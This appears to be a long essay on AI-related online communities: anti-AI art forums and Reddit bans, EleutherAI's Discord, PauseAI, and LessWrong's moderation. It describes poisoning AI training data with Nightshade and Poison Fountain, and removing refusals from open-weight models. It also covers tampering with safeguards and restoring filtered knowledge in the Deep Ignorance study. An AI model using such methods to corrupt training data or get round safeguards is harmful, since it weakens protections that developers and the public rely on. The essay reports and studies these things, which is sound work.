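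Lost income is the complaint outsiders understand most easily. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, the 19th-century English workers who broke machines, told the Czech magazine Respekt that illustrators and graphic designers now have a much cheaper competitor. In Respekt's *Několik bohatých firem nedemokraticky mění celou společnost. Odpor proti AI je přirozený*, he called AI a tool for managers, many of whom are content with what it produces. An illustrator loses the commission as soon as the client thinks a worse picture will do, which answers the common taunt that AI can't be both worthless and a threat to jobs.

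Members call the worse AI pictures "slop", and two of the anti-AI forums, r/aislop and r/FacebookAIslop, consist largely of examples. Other members object to the electricity that AI uses, or distrust AI companies regardless of what they make. The energy argument is weak against any single picture, which takes little power, but stronger against data centers as a whole, though these also run chatbots and programming agents.

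Defenders of AI art have a good case where no artist would have been paid. Someone with no training can turn an idea into an image within a minute, and a person who makes a portrait of a game character for fun usually hasn't taken a job from anybody. Defenders also point out that critics dismissed photography and digital painting as soulless. The comparison is fair as a warning against snobbery, but it doesn't address consent, because a camera, unlike an image generator, doesn't need millions of paintings to work.

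### Bans on AI pictures

Most people who encounter this dispute on Reddit do so through a rule in a forum about something else. *Does Your Sub-reddit Allow AI-Generated Content?* (2026), by two University of Washington students for r/under_the_algorithm, found that 706 of 4,335 subreddits with more than 100,000 members had a rule on AI-generated content by May 2026. Such rules existed in 35.5% of art and writing forums and 4.8% of health forums. Outright bans had become the most common kind, though a language model sorted the rules and the students checked only a tenth by hand.

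Few moderators cite the artists' ethical objections to AI. In the earlier *AI Rules?* data behind the students' project, only about 3% of AI rules appealed to ethics. One of these rules cited the "vehement opposition" of Hayao Miyazaki, Studio Ghibli's co-founder. About 24% of rules were partial bans, such as one that allowed AI fan art only if a person had substantially edited it, and 18% required a label.

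Labeling AI art was a compromise that failed on r/twinpeaks, a forum for fans of David Lynch's television series. Its moderators had argued for months about banning AI art. One of them, Free-IDK-Chicken, had twice proposed a ban and lost the vote. 404 Media's *Pissed-off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop* describes what happened next, in September 2025.

A moderator announced that AI-generated posts were welcome. The moderator granted that AI could hurt real artists, but added, "I don't think anything can stop the Ai train from coming". Members were to label their AI posts, on the honor system, so that others could filter them out, which the moderator called the best of both worlds.

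Fans responded by taking the policy literally, and for about two days they filled the forum with AI pictures of the show's hero, FBI agent Dale Cooper, and scripts written by ChatGPT. In one picture, Cooper did a touchdown dance on a football field while the murdered Laura Palmer screamed in the sky. Free-IDK-Chicken, who resigned over the affair, thought the announcement was condescending. She said its message was, in effect, that the moderators didn't care whether AI art was theft, as long as people could filter it out.

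On Thursday morning the moderators gave in. They deleted the protest posts and banned AI art and "ChatGPT-style content", including screenshots of Google's AI answers, which they said often contained misinformation.

The protest made the point that a filter lets a reader hide AI pictures but doesn't stop them from crowding out everything else for people who haven't set it, and that it depends on honest labels. The episode is weaker evidence of what most members wanted, since a few dozen people with an image generator can flood a forum. Lynch's own view didn't settle the matter. Defenders of AI art quote an interview in which he called AI incredible as a tool for creativity, but they often leave out his next remark, that there would be sadness, despair and horror if money were the bottom line.

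### Bans in programming forums

Programmers have restricted AI for different reasons. In April 2026 the moderators of r/programming, the largest programming forum on Reddit, banned all content about large language models. Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content* reported that the ban was a two-to-four-week trial to see how the forum changed. Some people suspected an April Fools' joke because of the timing.

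The ban covered discussion of AI tools as well as text written with them, so it went further than most art forums' rules. But its motive was more boredom with the subject than concern about theft. Some programmers who used AI every day welcomed it because they were tired of reading about which model other people preferred. Critics replied that Reddit users could already vote down posts they didn't want, and that readers had been voting these up. But votes rank the posts people notice, and an article about compilers gets few votes if nobody finds it among dozens about chatbots.

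r/opensource took a harder line in October, banning AI projects. The announcement drew about 1,400 comments in less than a day and had a net score of zero, according to Infobae's *Un foro de código abierto en Reddit vetó los proyectos con IA* (2026). Infobae interpreted the score as a sign of an evenly divided forum, but Reddit doesn't display post scores below zero, so opponents of the ban may have been well ahead. Supporters complained of months of hastily generated apps, which is close to the artists' complaint about slop.

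### Cloaking, poisoning and boycotts

Members also try to interfere with the AI systems themselves. Zhang and colleagues searched all posts in the 21 forums for the names of known tools and tactics, and found 1,678 that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete action against AI. The largest group, 564 posts, concerned image cloaking, in which an artist uses software to change a picture in ways people barely notice, so that a model trained on the picture learns the wrong things. Glaze hides the artist's style, while Nightshade is meant to make a model confuse one subject with another.

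In laboratory tests, fewer than 100 images treated with Nightshade could corrupt a leading image generator's output for a given prompt. Later researchers found that such protection weakens when the people training a model adapt to it or simply enlarge the images first. Members of these communities know this, and about 78% of threads on Glaze and nearly as many on Nightshade contained some skepticism. Even on pro-AI forums, only 22% of posts about these and similar tools criticized them, most often by questioning whether they work, and two posts said artists were free to use them.

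A few programmers target text and code instead. Poison Fountain is a service that feeds web crawlers plausible pages full of deliberate mistakes. Some of its output has reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers train on. But the service depends heavily on one person, who wrote more than half of the posts on its subreddit. Of the boycotts and moves to other sites, members most often mentioned moving to Cara, a social network for artists that keeps out AI images.

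### Accusations against human artists

Bans on AI pictures give members a reason to hunt for them, and members sometimes accuse artists who painted their own work. In December 2022 a moderator of r/Art banned the illustrator Ben Moran, who offered to show the working files. The moderator replied that the picture looked so much like AI that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and advised finding another style. In June 2024 the artist Johanna Tarkela asked people to compare a picture with the artist's portfolio before accusing anyone, because a detection website had labelled her work machine-generated and people were repeating this as fact. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, she wrote that "it's no fun to work on your craft for decades" and then hear that your work is machine-generated.

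False accusations like these are a predictable result of looking for something uncommon. If 1 picture in 100 on a forum is AI-made, and members flag 90% of those but also 5% of the rest, about 85% of their accusations are false.

The true share of AI pictures may well have been lower. Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits*, found that fewer than 0.2% of image posts through the end of 2023 were either openly AI-made or accused of being so. Openly AI-made posts dwindled over time, while accusations persisted and grew more hostile in tone. The researchers couldn't count AI pictures that nobody admitted to or noticed. Image generators have improved a great deal since, so members probably miss more AI pictures now.

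### Insults and harassment

Zhang and colleagues used software to record whom each post attacked and to label the post toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough that someone would likely leave the discussion.

| Type of forum | Posts analyzed | Toxic | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
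| Both sides | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both camps about equally |
| General AI | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

The difference between the two camps isn't statistically reliable. Posts from r/DefendingAIArt made up 94% of the pro-AI total, so the pro-AI rate of 35.6% mostly reflects that forum. The three smaller pro-AI forums together had a rate of 9.8%. The difference between the 21 forums and general ones is much too large to explain that way. The rate in the 21 forums has hardly changed since 2024, even in months when the number of posts rose sharply.

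People who posted about actions against AI, such as using Glaze, had about 31% lower odds of ever posting something toxic than equally active members of the same forum.

Harassment is harder to count. The researchers read 25 posts about harassing or pressuring the other side. In these, some pro-AI users asked others to report opponents to Reddit's administrators or to vote together, while some anti-AI users reported AI images as spam or reposted AI videos elsewhere to set off copyright filters. Seven of the 12 pro-AI posts documented abuse against their own side, including a campaign against an independent game developer. The 25 posts are a minimum, because the search relied on keywords about tools and tactics and would have missed most ordinary abuse.

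### Extinction warnings as hype

Many opponents of AI art distrust warnings about extinction because the warnings come from the companies they distrust most. Merchant made this argument early, in a March 2023 column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be", which he discussed in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (Hendrix, 2023). Many engineers on Hacker News also see the warnings as marketing, but artists further object that while the public debates what a superintelligence might do, nobody is asking companies to pay for the pictures they took.

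In September 2026, The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* called superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink", arguing that the more people discuss what AI might decide, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. But it also welcomed the fact that alarm about superintelligence had lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. Extinction warnings needn't come at the expense of artists if they produce rules that Congress would otherwise never have considered.

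A deeper disagreement is about what AI can do. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes a common view among left-wing critics that a language model only guesses the next word, as the writer Cory Doctorow says, and so can't become dangerous in the way the warnings describe. Someone who believes this will naturally take a warning about superintelligence as advertising. The view was easier to hold before AI systems found new mathematical proofs that computers could check. But critics can abandon it and keep their complaints about consent and income, which don't depend on AI being stupid.

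In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the programmer Alex Wennerberg (2026) accepts that AI safety researchers are sincere and asks why so few people believe them. Wennerberg recalls asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why campaigners against extinction from AI and protesters against data centers stay apart, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg blames the disbelief on how the researchers behave. Most people who expected humanity to die soon would be frantic, but safety researchers publish charts and carefully qualified posts, and some work for the companies they fear, so protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates seem more believable.

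Tone is poor evidence of what someone believes, since a surgeon can discuss a likely death calmly. Jacob Coxon's resignation only partly supports the theory, because many skeptics called even his resignation publicity.

Wennerberg's stronger point is about goals. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, prefers that developers slow down and build superintelligence once they know how to align it. It considers a permanent stop unrealistic. An illustrator who wants image generators gone would get only a delay from the preferred plan.

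### Signs of an alliance

The two groups agree more about the next few years. Both want governments to restrain the companies and distrust promises of self-regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders, long a critic of large companies, has also taken up the extinction warnings and visited Yudkowsky's research institute in 2026. Fear of extinction is also common outside both groups. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of US voters think AI is at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival.

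r/AIDangers, whose members discuss jobs and deepfakes as well as extinction, is the clearest meeting place on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues counted it among the 15 anti-AI forums. It received 3,855 posts, about 3% of the anti-AI total.

Evidence of joint campaigns is thin. In the posts about actions in the 21 forums, the PauseAI campaign came up twice and QuitGPT, a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, came up 11 times. These counts are so small that they show only that neither campaign was a major subject there. Cara came up 62 times, but the researchers searched for it by name and not for either campaign, so its count can't be fairly compared with theirs.

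In the argument over r/programming's ban, one opponent of AI wrote that the anti-AI movement was about decent living conditions and that most of its members didn't believe in the singularity. This is one person's impression of a large and varied group.

Nobody seems to have counted how many accounts post both on forums such as r/antiai and on r/ControlProblem, though the public archives that Zhang and colleagues used would allow it. A researcher could compare the overlap with that between other forums of similar size, then check whether art or fear of extinction first drew in the people who post on both. Accounts that moved from r/ArtistHate to r/ControlProblem after Coxon's resignation would be good evidence that the warnings were persuading artists.

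## Discord servers for open research and AI safety activism

Reddit suits people who want to argue about AI, but those who want to write code together or plan a protest often move to Discord. Volunteers can ask a question there, get an answer within minutes and keep talking to whoever answered. The best-documented example is EleutherAI, a research group that began as a Discord server in 2020.

### What live chat makes easy, and what it costs

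Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) described in *EleutherAI* how the server worked from the inside. Anyone could join, and almost every channel was open to everyone. Some channels were for general talk and others for a single project, and people outside a project could read its channel and offer help. A member with an idea usually ran the first experiment alone, then recruited volunteers in the chat. Once the plan was clear, the member could ask for a share of the group's donated computing.

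Discord's association with video games kept the tone light, and members felt free to share half-supported guesses and failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish. Ideas also spread fast. In 2021 members of the art channel were making pictures with the help of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption. One of them noticed that adding "3d render" to a request improved the result and guessed that "unreal engine", the name of a video-game graphics program, would work too. EleutherAI (2021) recalled that it worked very well and became one of the channel's standard tricks.

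Members held some meetings by voice, including reading groups and a casual weekly chat. They did nearly everything else in writing, so people in distant time zones could catch up later.

Organizers can use Discord's roles to give people access in stages, but EleutherAI made only light use of them. According to an older EleutherAI FAQ, the server showed some core contributors' names in purple or green. In the same FAQ, EleutherAI invited beginners to read along but sent them to other servers for lessons.

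Phang and colleagues admitted that working this way had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and outsiders could take an idea from the chat and publish it first. The group sometimes cited its own tweets to correct the record. Organizers carefully considered the risks of each model they released, but they couldn't check every conversation for dangerous information.

The archive can also lose material, because organizers can delete channels. When the group chose its name in 2020, co-founder Connor Leahy announced that he would delete an unneeded channel within a few days and told members to copy anything they wanted to keep.

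### How volunteers built the Pile and GPT-NeoX

By mid-2020, OpenAI had described GPT-3, then the leading language model, but had not released it. On another programmer's Discord server, Leahy joked about building a copy, and someone replied that they should actually do it. Leahy had free access to Google's AI chips through a research program. He, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded their own server that July.

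OpenAI hadn't released its training text either, so the volunteers assembled their own. They released the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, on New Year's Day 2021. The next day they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would lend them chips for free to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

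| Model | Released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Early 2022 | 20 billion |
| GPT-3, for comparison | Described by OpenAI in 2020 | 175 billion |

The volunteers thought of GPT-Neo as practice and left the finished models on their hard drives for months. They were surprised when people downloaded the models more than 100,000 times. GPT-J performed about as well as the GPT-3 model closest to it in size.

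EleutherAI discovered by accident that GPT-NeoX-20B kept improving when it was trained on the same text again. After the model had been trained on the whole Pile once, about 300 billion tokens, the team started again from the beginning to see what would happen. EleutherAI recounts that they stopped at 400 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-3. A few months later, Google's DeepMind published a study showing that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. It also recommended roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

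EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3. A global chip shortage delayed the project by months, and by the time the hardware arrived, other organizations were releasing large models. Anyone could join the server, but the project depended throughout on a few people and a few donors.

### Alignment work, and the move to paid staff

The founders said early on that safety research was a main reason to build the models. In 2021 members published an essay on the Alignment Forum about what ever-larger models would mean for alignment, and the server hosted a reading group on the subject. One visitor found the server unexpectedly terrifying because people would discuss a good test result and then joke just as happily about AGI taking the Earth apart.

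EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in early 2023, explaining that members could not keep doing advanced research on top of a 40-hour working week. By then, more than 20 regular contributors were working on research full time. Leahy and Black had left to run Conjecture, an alignment company, and other members had started groups for medical AI and for training models on human preferences.

The EleutherAI institute is now smaller and lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It still works mainly through its public server, but it asks people who want to learn about AI research to mostly watch. Its current work includes openly licensed training text, tools for testing models, and studies of deception and sycophancy. It reports more than 200 papers and over 100 million model downloads.

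According to EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community*, the community has more than 200 active members a month and includes people from over 30 countries. The institute has also given more than $1 million to community projects.

The best way for newcomers to get involved is now a mentored summer program, which grew out of a conversation in the server's off-topic channel. Members had noticed that many newcomers wanted to help but had no research experience. The organizers expected about 100 applications for the first program, in August 2025, and received more than 500. EleutherAI reported that they accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end. The work led to at least four workshop papers. Keeping about 70% of participants is a good result, since many volunteer projects lose more than 30%, although the organizers had chosen these volunteers from a much larger pool.

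### LAION's two servers

LAION, a German non-profit that collects training data for image models, also developed on Discord but kept more of its work private. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it had a public server with many private threads and a second, entirely private server where much of the research took place until it was ready to share.

LAION's best-known product is LAION-5B, a 2022 list of almost six billion links to captioned images. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on part of that list. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

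Private channels gave LAION time to finish its work, but outsiders found this problem because the list was public. Publishing the list had also put copies on computers that LAION didn't control, so withdrawing it could not remove them all.

### Whether releasing models helps safety

The same dilemma applies to models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues for publishing them because researchers without a large budget can't study how a model works internally unless they have the model itself, and because it is better to study such systems before they become dangerous. The group also argued that more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple the method was. It reasoned that if volunteers with donated computers could copy GPT-3, almost anybody could.

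That last step is weak because a small-time fraudster can't easily borrow chips from Google and CoreWeave, as the volunteers did. In 2023 a seller offered criminals WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails that was reportedly built on GPT-J. The seller probably couldn't have trained a comparable model from scratch. The argument is much stronger for governments and large companies, which could have built their own models.

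Critics also worried that open models would speed up AI development in general. In an exchange under a LessWrong poll, *How harmful are improvements in AI*, a member of EleutherAI said the best outcome would be new alignment methods that still work on superhuman systems. The person questioning them accepted that the group's models help safety research. The models could still help other AI work as much or more, because a company can use the same model, data and training code to build a better product.

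EleutherAI decided not to release any model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That example is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so it is little guide to which models between those sizes EleutherAI would release. Leahy's new company, Conjecture, was more cautious and decided not to publish its models by default.

People can strip the refusals out of a model once they have its weights, so EleutherAI has looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters in the same way, except that they removed documents likely to help with biological weapons from the training data of some. Software searched more than 400 million documents for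 about 6,000 specialist terms. The simplest version rejected any document that contained two or more of them, and another used a small classifier to check those documents again.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, reports that the best filtered models did little better than guessing on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions about the relevant biology and lost little general knowledge. The team then attacked its own models by training them further on 300 million tokens of expert papers. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. An alternative safeguard, added after training, failed after minor tampering.

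Given a summary of the relevant paper, a filtered model scored almost as well as an unfiltered one, so someone who connects the model to a search engine could restore much of what the filter took out. The test is also multiple-choice, so areoform's objection about laboratory skill applies to it.

The case for openness was strongest for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were no better than models OpenAI already sold access to. It is weaker for open models close to the most capable ones, because nobody can recall a released model if someone discovers a dangerous use for it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and notes that there is little research on safety tools made for open-weight models.

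### Stampy and AISafety.info

Other volunteers explain AI safety to beginners. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos on the subject, started a Discord server for his viewers, and members built a bot called Stampy. The name refers to a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to collect stamps and which destroys the world to get more. The bot copied questions from YouTube comments into the chat, where members drafted replies. Members marked good replies with a stamp emoji, and stamps counted for more when they came from people who had earned many themselves.

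The project grew into AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website that volunteers write and edit. New helpers introduce themselves on the server. Chat is a poor place to keep explanations because the same questions come up again within weeks, so the volunteers write one good answer on the website and link to it.

In 2023 the team also ran monthly threads that invited beginners to ask anything. One person asked why people who fear extinction say so little about how AI would actually kill everyone, a common objection on Hacker News too. An editor pointed to the project's article on how a superintelligent AI could use the internet to affect the physical world. Because the details needed to convince a skeptic are also the risky ones to publish, the editor then asked readers which gaps in the argument the team could fill without giving useful information to people who want to do harm.

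### PauseAI's server

PauseAI, the campaign to halt development of the most powerful AI, began in Utrecht in May 2023 and protested that month outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. Its public Discord server is the easiest way to get involved. Anyone with the link can join, read for a while, and then find a local group or help with a campaign. The website lists tasks ranging in effort from emailing a politician to organizing a protest, and has advice on writing to legislators.

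A Discord server suits this kind of campaign because supporters are few and scattered. Five people in one city can ask someone in another country how they got a permit or what they wrote on their leaflets. Separate national organizations do much of the lobbying. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) profiled the movement shortly after Holly Elmore, who founded and runs PauseAI US, demonstrated on Capitol Hill.

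PauseAI's clearest result with legislators is an August 2025 letter, organized by its British group and signed by 60 members of the UK Parliament. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. Sixty signatures are an achievement for a small group, but the letter didn't bind the company to anything.

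### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had traveled there to kill Altman, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and tried to break the glass doors with a chair. It also alleges that he was carrying a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses.

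He also faces a state charge of attempted murder and has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that his public defender said he was in acute psychosis at the time and was now getting treatment. She had earlier called the case a "property crime, at best", according to ABC News. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. The defendant is presumed innocent, and the charges don't establish his motive.

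According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the man accused of the attack joined its Discord server about two years beforehand and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and gave him a warning. PauseAI says he had no role in the group, joined no campaign and attended no event. It condemned the attack and banned him from the server. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that Discord also banned him, for "off-platform behavior".

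PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group known for direct action against OpenAI, both said he had never been a member. Whether that is right depends on what "member" means. Discord calls everyone who joins a server a member, while an activist group usually means someone who takes part in its work. A headline could therefore accurately link him to PauseAI's server and still mislead readers about his place in the movement.

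When PauseAI banned him, a moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual. Colleagues stopped the deletion once they realized investigators might need the messages. Deleting a banned person's posts makes sense when the person is a spammer, but after a violent crime it destroys evidence. Here it would also have made PauseAI's own account harder to check.

Some commentators used the attack to call the whole movement dangerous. PauseAI answered that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful groups they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. That argument is plausible, but this case is a poor test of it because the attacker seems to have had almost no contact with the group beyond a few dozen messages. Critics can reply that warnings of extinction may push an unstable person toward violence. If his lawyer is right about his mental state, it is hard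 to tell how much any argument about AI contributed to the attack.

Moderators can act only on the messages they see. One ambiguous message in two years is weak grounds for a ban, and a ban wouldn't have stopped him from traveling to San Francisco. Talking to him privately after the warning might have been more useful, since the moderators could have learned whether he was joking, angry or ill.

### What outsiders can learn about a Discord server

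Everything public about those 34 messages comes from PauseAI. Its statement doesn't reproduce the ambiguous message, so readers can't judge whether a warning was enough. Investigators can demand the messages from Discord, but journalists and researchers can't.

Most of what is known about EleutherAI also comes from people who ran it. Phang and colleagues reported that some people with little background in computing became core contributors within weeks. They described this as anecdotal, and nobody counted the newcomers who could not follow the discussions and left.

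Member counts don't show what people do on a server. In August 2026, Discord's directory listed 853,805 members for OpenAI's official server, with 86,358 (10%) online. Another server, Learn AI Together, had 100,311 members, with 5% online. Being online means only that someone is using Discord, and they may be playing a game with friends. EleutherAI's figure of 200 active members a month is more useful because it describes what people do, but it can't be compared with either server's total.

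Researchers can collect messages on a large scale from open servers. In 2025 a Brazilian team published more than two billion messages from 3,167 servers found through Discord's public directory. Such a collection leaves out unlisted servers, private channels and anything moderators had already deleted. It would not have included LAION's second server, where much of the group's research took place.

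## How these communities differ from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, has become one of the main places where people who work on alignment post arguments and criticize each other's. Its moderators publish a log of what they reject, while outsiders rarely see what Discord moderators delete. LessWrong's staff also run the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for researchers that opened in 2018.

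### Who can post

On Hacker News and many subreddits, a post appears immediately and other users determine how widely it is seen. On LessWrong, an administrator reads anything a newcomer writes before it appears. In 2023, after ChatGPT brought a rush of newcomers, one moderator compared a first post to a university application. The moderator advised people whose posts on AI weren't good enough to read for about 16 hours, think about one unanswered question for about four, and try again.

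r/ControlProblem's moderators ask newcomers to read as well, but they can't check. LessWrong's moderators judge the post itself, and may reject it for repeating an argument that members have already answered at length. One example in the 2023 discussion was that people could simply unplug a dangerous computer. On Hacker News somebody raised that very point after Jacob Coxon's resignation and got several replies. Hacker News users end up explaining the same thing over and over, but the person who asked does get an answer.

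In the summer of 2025, the standard reason most often listed for rejected posts in LessWrong's *Moderation Log* was that the author had relied on a language model. Many of these posts proposed a new theory of mind or time, or a "symbolic" system developed in conversation with ChatGPT, much like the posts that r/accelerate's moderators were banning.

A strict filter can also exclude potentially useful comments. The log includes rejected comments from someone who said they had taught a course on AI safety at Princeton and offered to share the slides, and from a beekeeper who thought a LessWrong writer was badly informed about bees.

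The Alignment Forum is harder to get into. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, 50 to 100 members could post directly, and working on alignment professionally did not by itself qualify someone to do so. Everyone else's posts go into a review queue. The staff decide within three days and explain any rejection in at least one sentence.

In the meantime, the post appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment on it, so rejected writers still have some audience. Members can also promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum. The staff accept missing some good posts because they want researchers to trust that everything on the Forum is worth reading.

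### How much a vote counts

Every vote on Reddit has the same weight. On LessWrong, a vote's weight depends on the voter's karma and on whether they cast a normal vote or hold the button down for a strong one. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from someone with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 1 point from someone with no karma, 6 at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000.

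Suppose 30 people with no karma upvote a post, and three people with 25,000 karma each downvote it. On Reddit the post would have a net score of +27. On LessWrong the newcomers add 30 points even if they vote strongly, because their normal and strong votes are both worth 1. The three veterans subtract 6 points if they vote normally, leaving the post with 24, or 30 points if they vote strongly, leaving it with zero.

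Supporters of weighted voting say it stops a crowd of new arrivals from taking over whenever a post becomes popular. r/singularity had no such weighting in 2023, when its 1.6 million new members each had the same vote as people who had been there since 2008. Vote strength also rises slowly with karma, so someone with 25,000 karma has 250 times as much as someone with 100 but only about three times the strong vote.

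*Revisiting the Karma System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which weights votes much as LessWrong does, argues that this weighting lets a small group decide what others see and so encourages groupthink. Its author had published fewer than a dozen posts and already had a strong vote worth 5 points. People earn karma by writing things that existing members like, so a skeptic of extinction warnings on LessWrong is partly asking for approval from people who gained their influence by taking the warnings seriously.

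LessWrong gives comments a second score for agreement, so a reader can reward a good argument while marking it as wrong. In a 2023 discussion of moderation, one reader strongly agreed with a comment by a harsh critic of the site but gave it only a single upvote because of its tone. On Reddit and Hacker News, a reader can express only one of those opinions by voting.

### LessWrong's rule on AI-written text

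LessWrong's old rule required writers who used AI to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post, and to avoid typical chatbot style. In practice this amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on newcomers and very inconsistently on established members.

In March 2026 LessWrong's moderators replaced the site's policy on AI-written text. Writers must now put such text, including anything a model substantially rewrote, in a labelled block that names the model. Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited doesn't need a label. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector, including posts by established members, and the moderators lowered the score that triggers rejection.

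Their reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If someone writes "I was surprised by this result", readers take it as evidence about the result, but a model can add that sentence when nobody was surprised. They therefore care about more than quality, which is often the only concern on Reddit, where moderators mostly want to keep out slop.

Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher on the inner workings of AI models, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it in his own style, and edits the result. A moderator answered that the posts, which had all scored 0.0 on the detector, were fine, and that light editing of dictated text needed no label. Nanda then suggested that writers could simply declare that they stood by every word, but the moderators had found that even high-karma users were poor judges of whether that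 was true.

Another moderator thought the new rule was too relaxed and wanted AI text to look like a quotation. *A Letter to the Editor*, by a new member who had studied the rejection log to learn the site's customs, raised the opposite concern, that such a rule would catch edge cases.

### Probabilities, shared texts and names

LessWrong users expect people to attach numbers to their predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a LessWrong post, argued that progress would be slower than a well-known forecast predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asked its author for the date by which there was a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best programmers. The author doubted that a number was better than "I don't know", but Kokotajlo kept asking until they found that their real disagreement was about the ten years after 2027. On r/singularity, by contrast, a user can display "AGI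 2027" for years without anyone asking what it means.

LessWrong readers may also want to see a forecast's inputs. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader asked another for the median value of every adjustable parameter in a forecasting model. Some members also bet. The forecasters offered Jan Kulveit, a critic, eight-to-one odds that their new forecast would prove more accurate than an earlier one by Kokotajlo.

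Members also share a reading list, above all the Sequences, essays by Yudkowsky that run to more than half a million words. Writers can then use terms from this reading without explaining them, such as the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, and "instrumental convergence", the claim that systems with different goals would want many of the same things, such as money and not being switched off. These terms save members time but exclude other people. One critic complained in 2023 that the essential texts were long, scattered and partly out of date, and that academic knowledge was easier to find.

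Hacker News and Reddit users write faster and joke more than LessWrong and Alignment Forum users, as they did within minutes of the news about the Hugging Face break-in. Many LessWrong users also use pseudonyms, so anonymity is a smaller difference than it may seem.

### "AI 2027" on Hacker News

All these habits showed when people argued about *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with charts and research papers attached, which the AI Futures Project published on April 3, 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that take over the company's research. In one ending, the company races ahead and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other it slows down in time. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped with the writing. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

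Tenoke (2025) posted the link on Hacker News the same day, and the thread reached 949 points and 621 comments. Many objections were about the genre. One reader thought the opening paragraphs were reasonable but the rest read like science fiction, and wanted to see the slowest plausible path as well as the fastest. Someone replied that the AI of 2025 would have sounded like science fiction three years earlier.

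Other readers objected to the authors, asking why the biggest predictions always come from people who don't build the technology. One user answered by listing the authors' backgrounds, which included a job at OpenAI and first place in a forecasting competition. Another compared the list to the résumés of OpenAI's former board members. Several thought the scenario was hostile to China because the Chinese companies in it catch up by stealing.

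Users mostly answered each other. In a sub-thread started by mchusma, one user said that the story followed an exponential curve and ignored physical limits on making and connecting chips. Another replied with a link to the project's forecast of computing power. Somebody else complained that people were attacking the story and not the research behind it, which was also consistent with similar events taking eight to ten years.

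### "AI 2027" on LessWrong and Reddit

Critics on LessWrong focused on the numbers in *AI 2027*. Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, pointed out that the forecast's authors gave 2028, 2030 or 2033 as their median dates for a superhuman coder, and so didn't believe the date in their own title. Two of them, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, joined the discussion in the comments.

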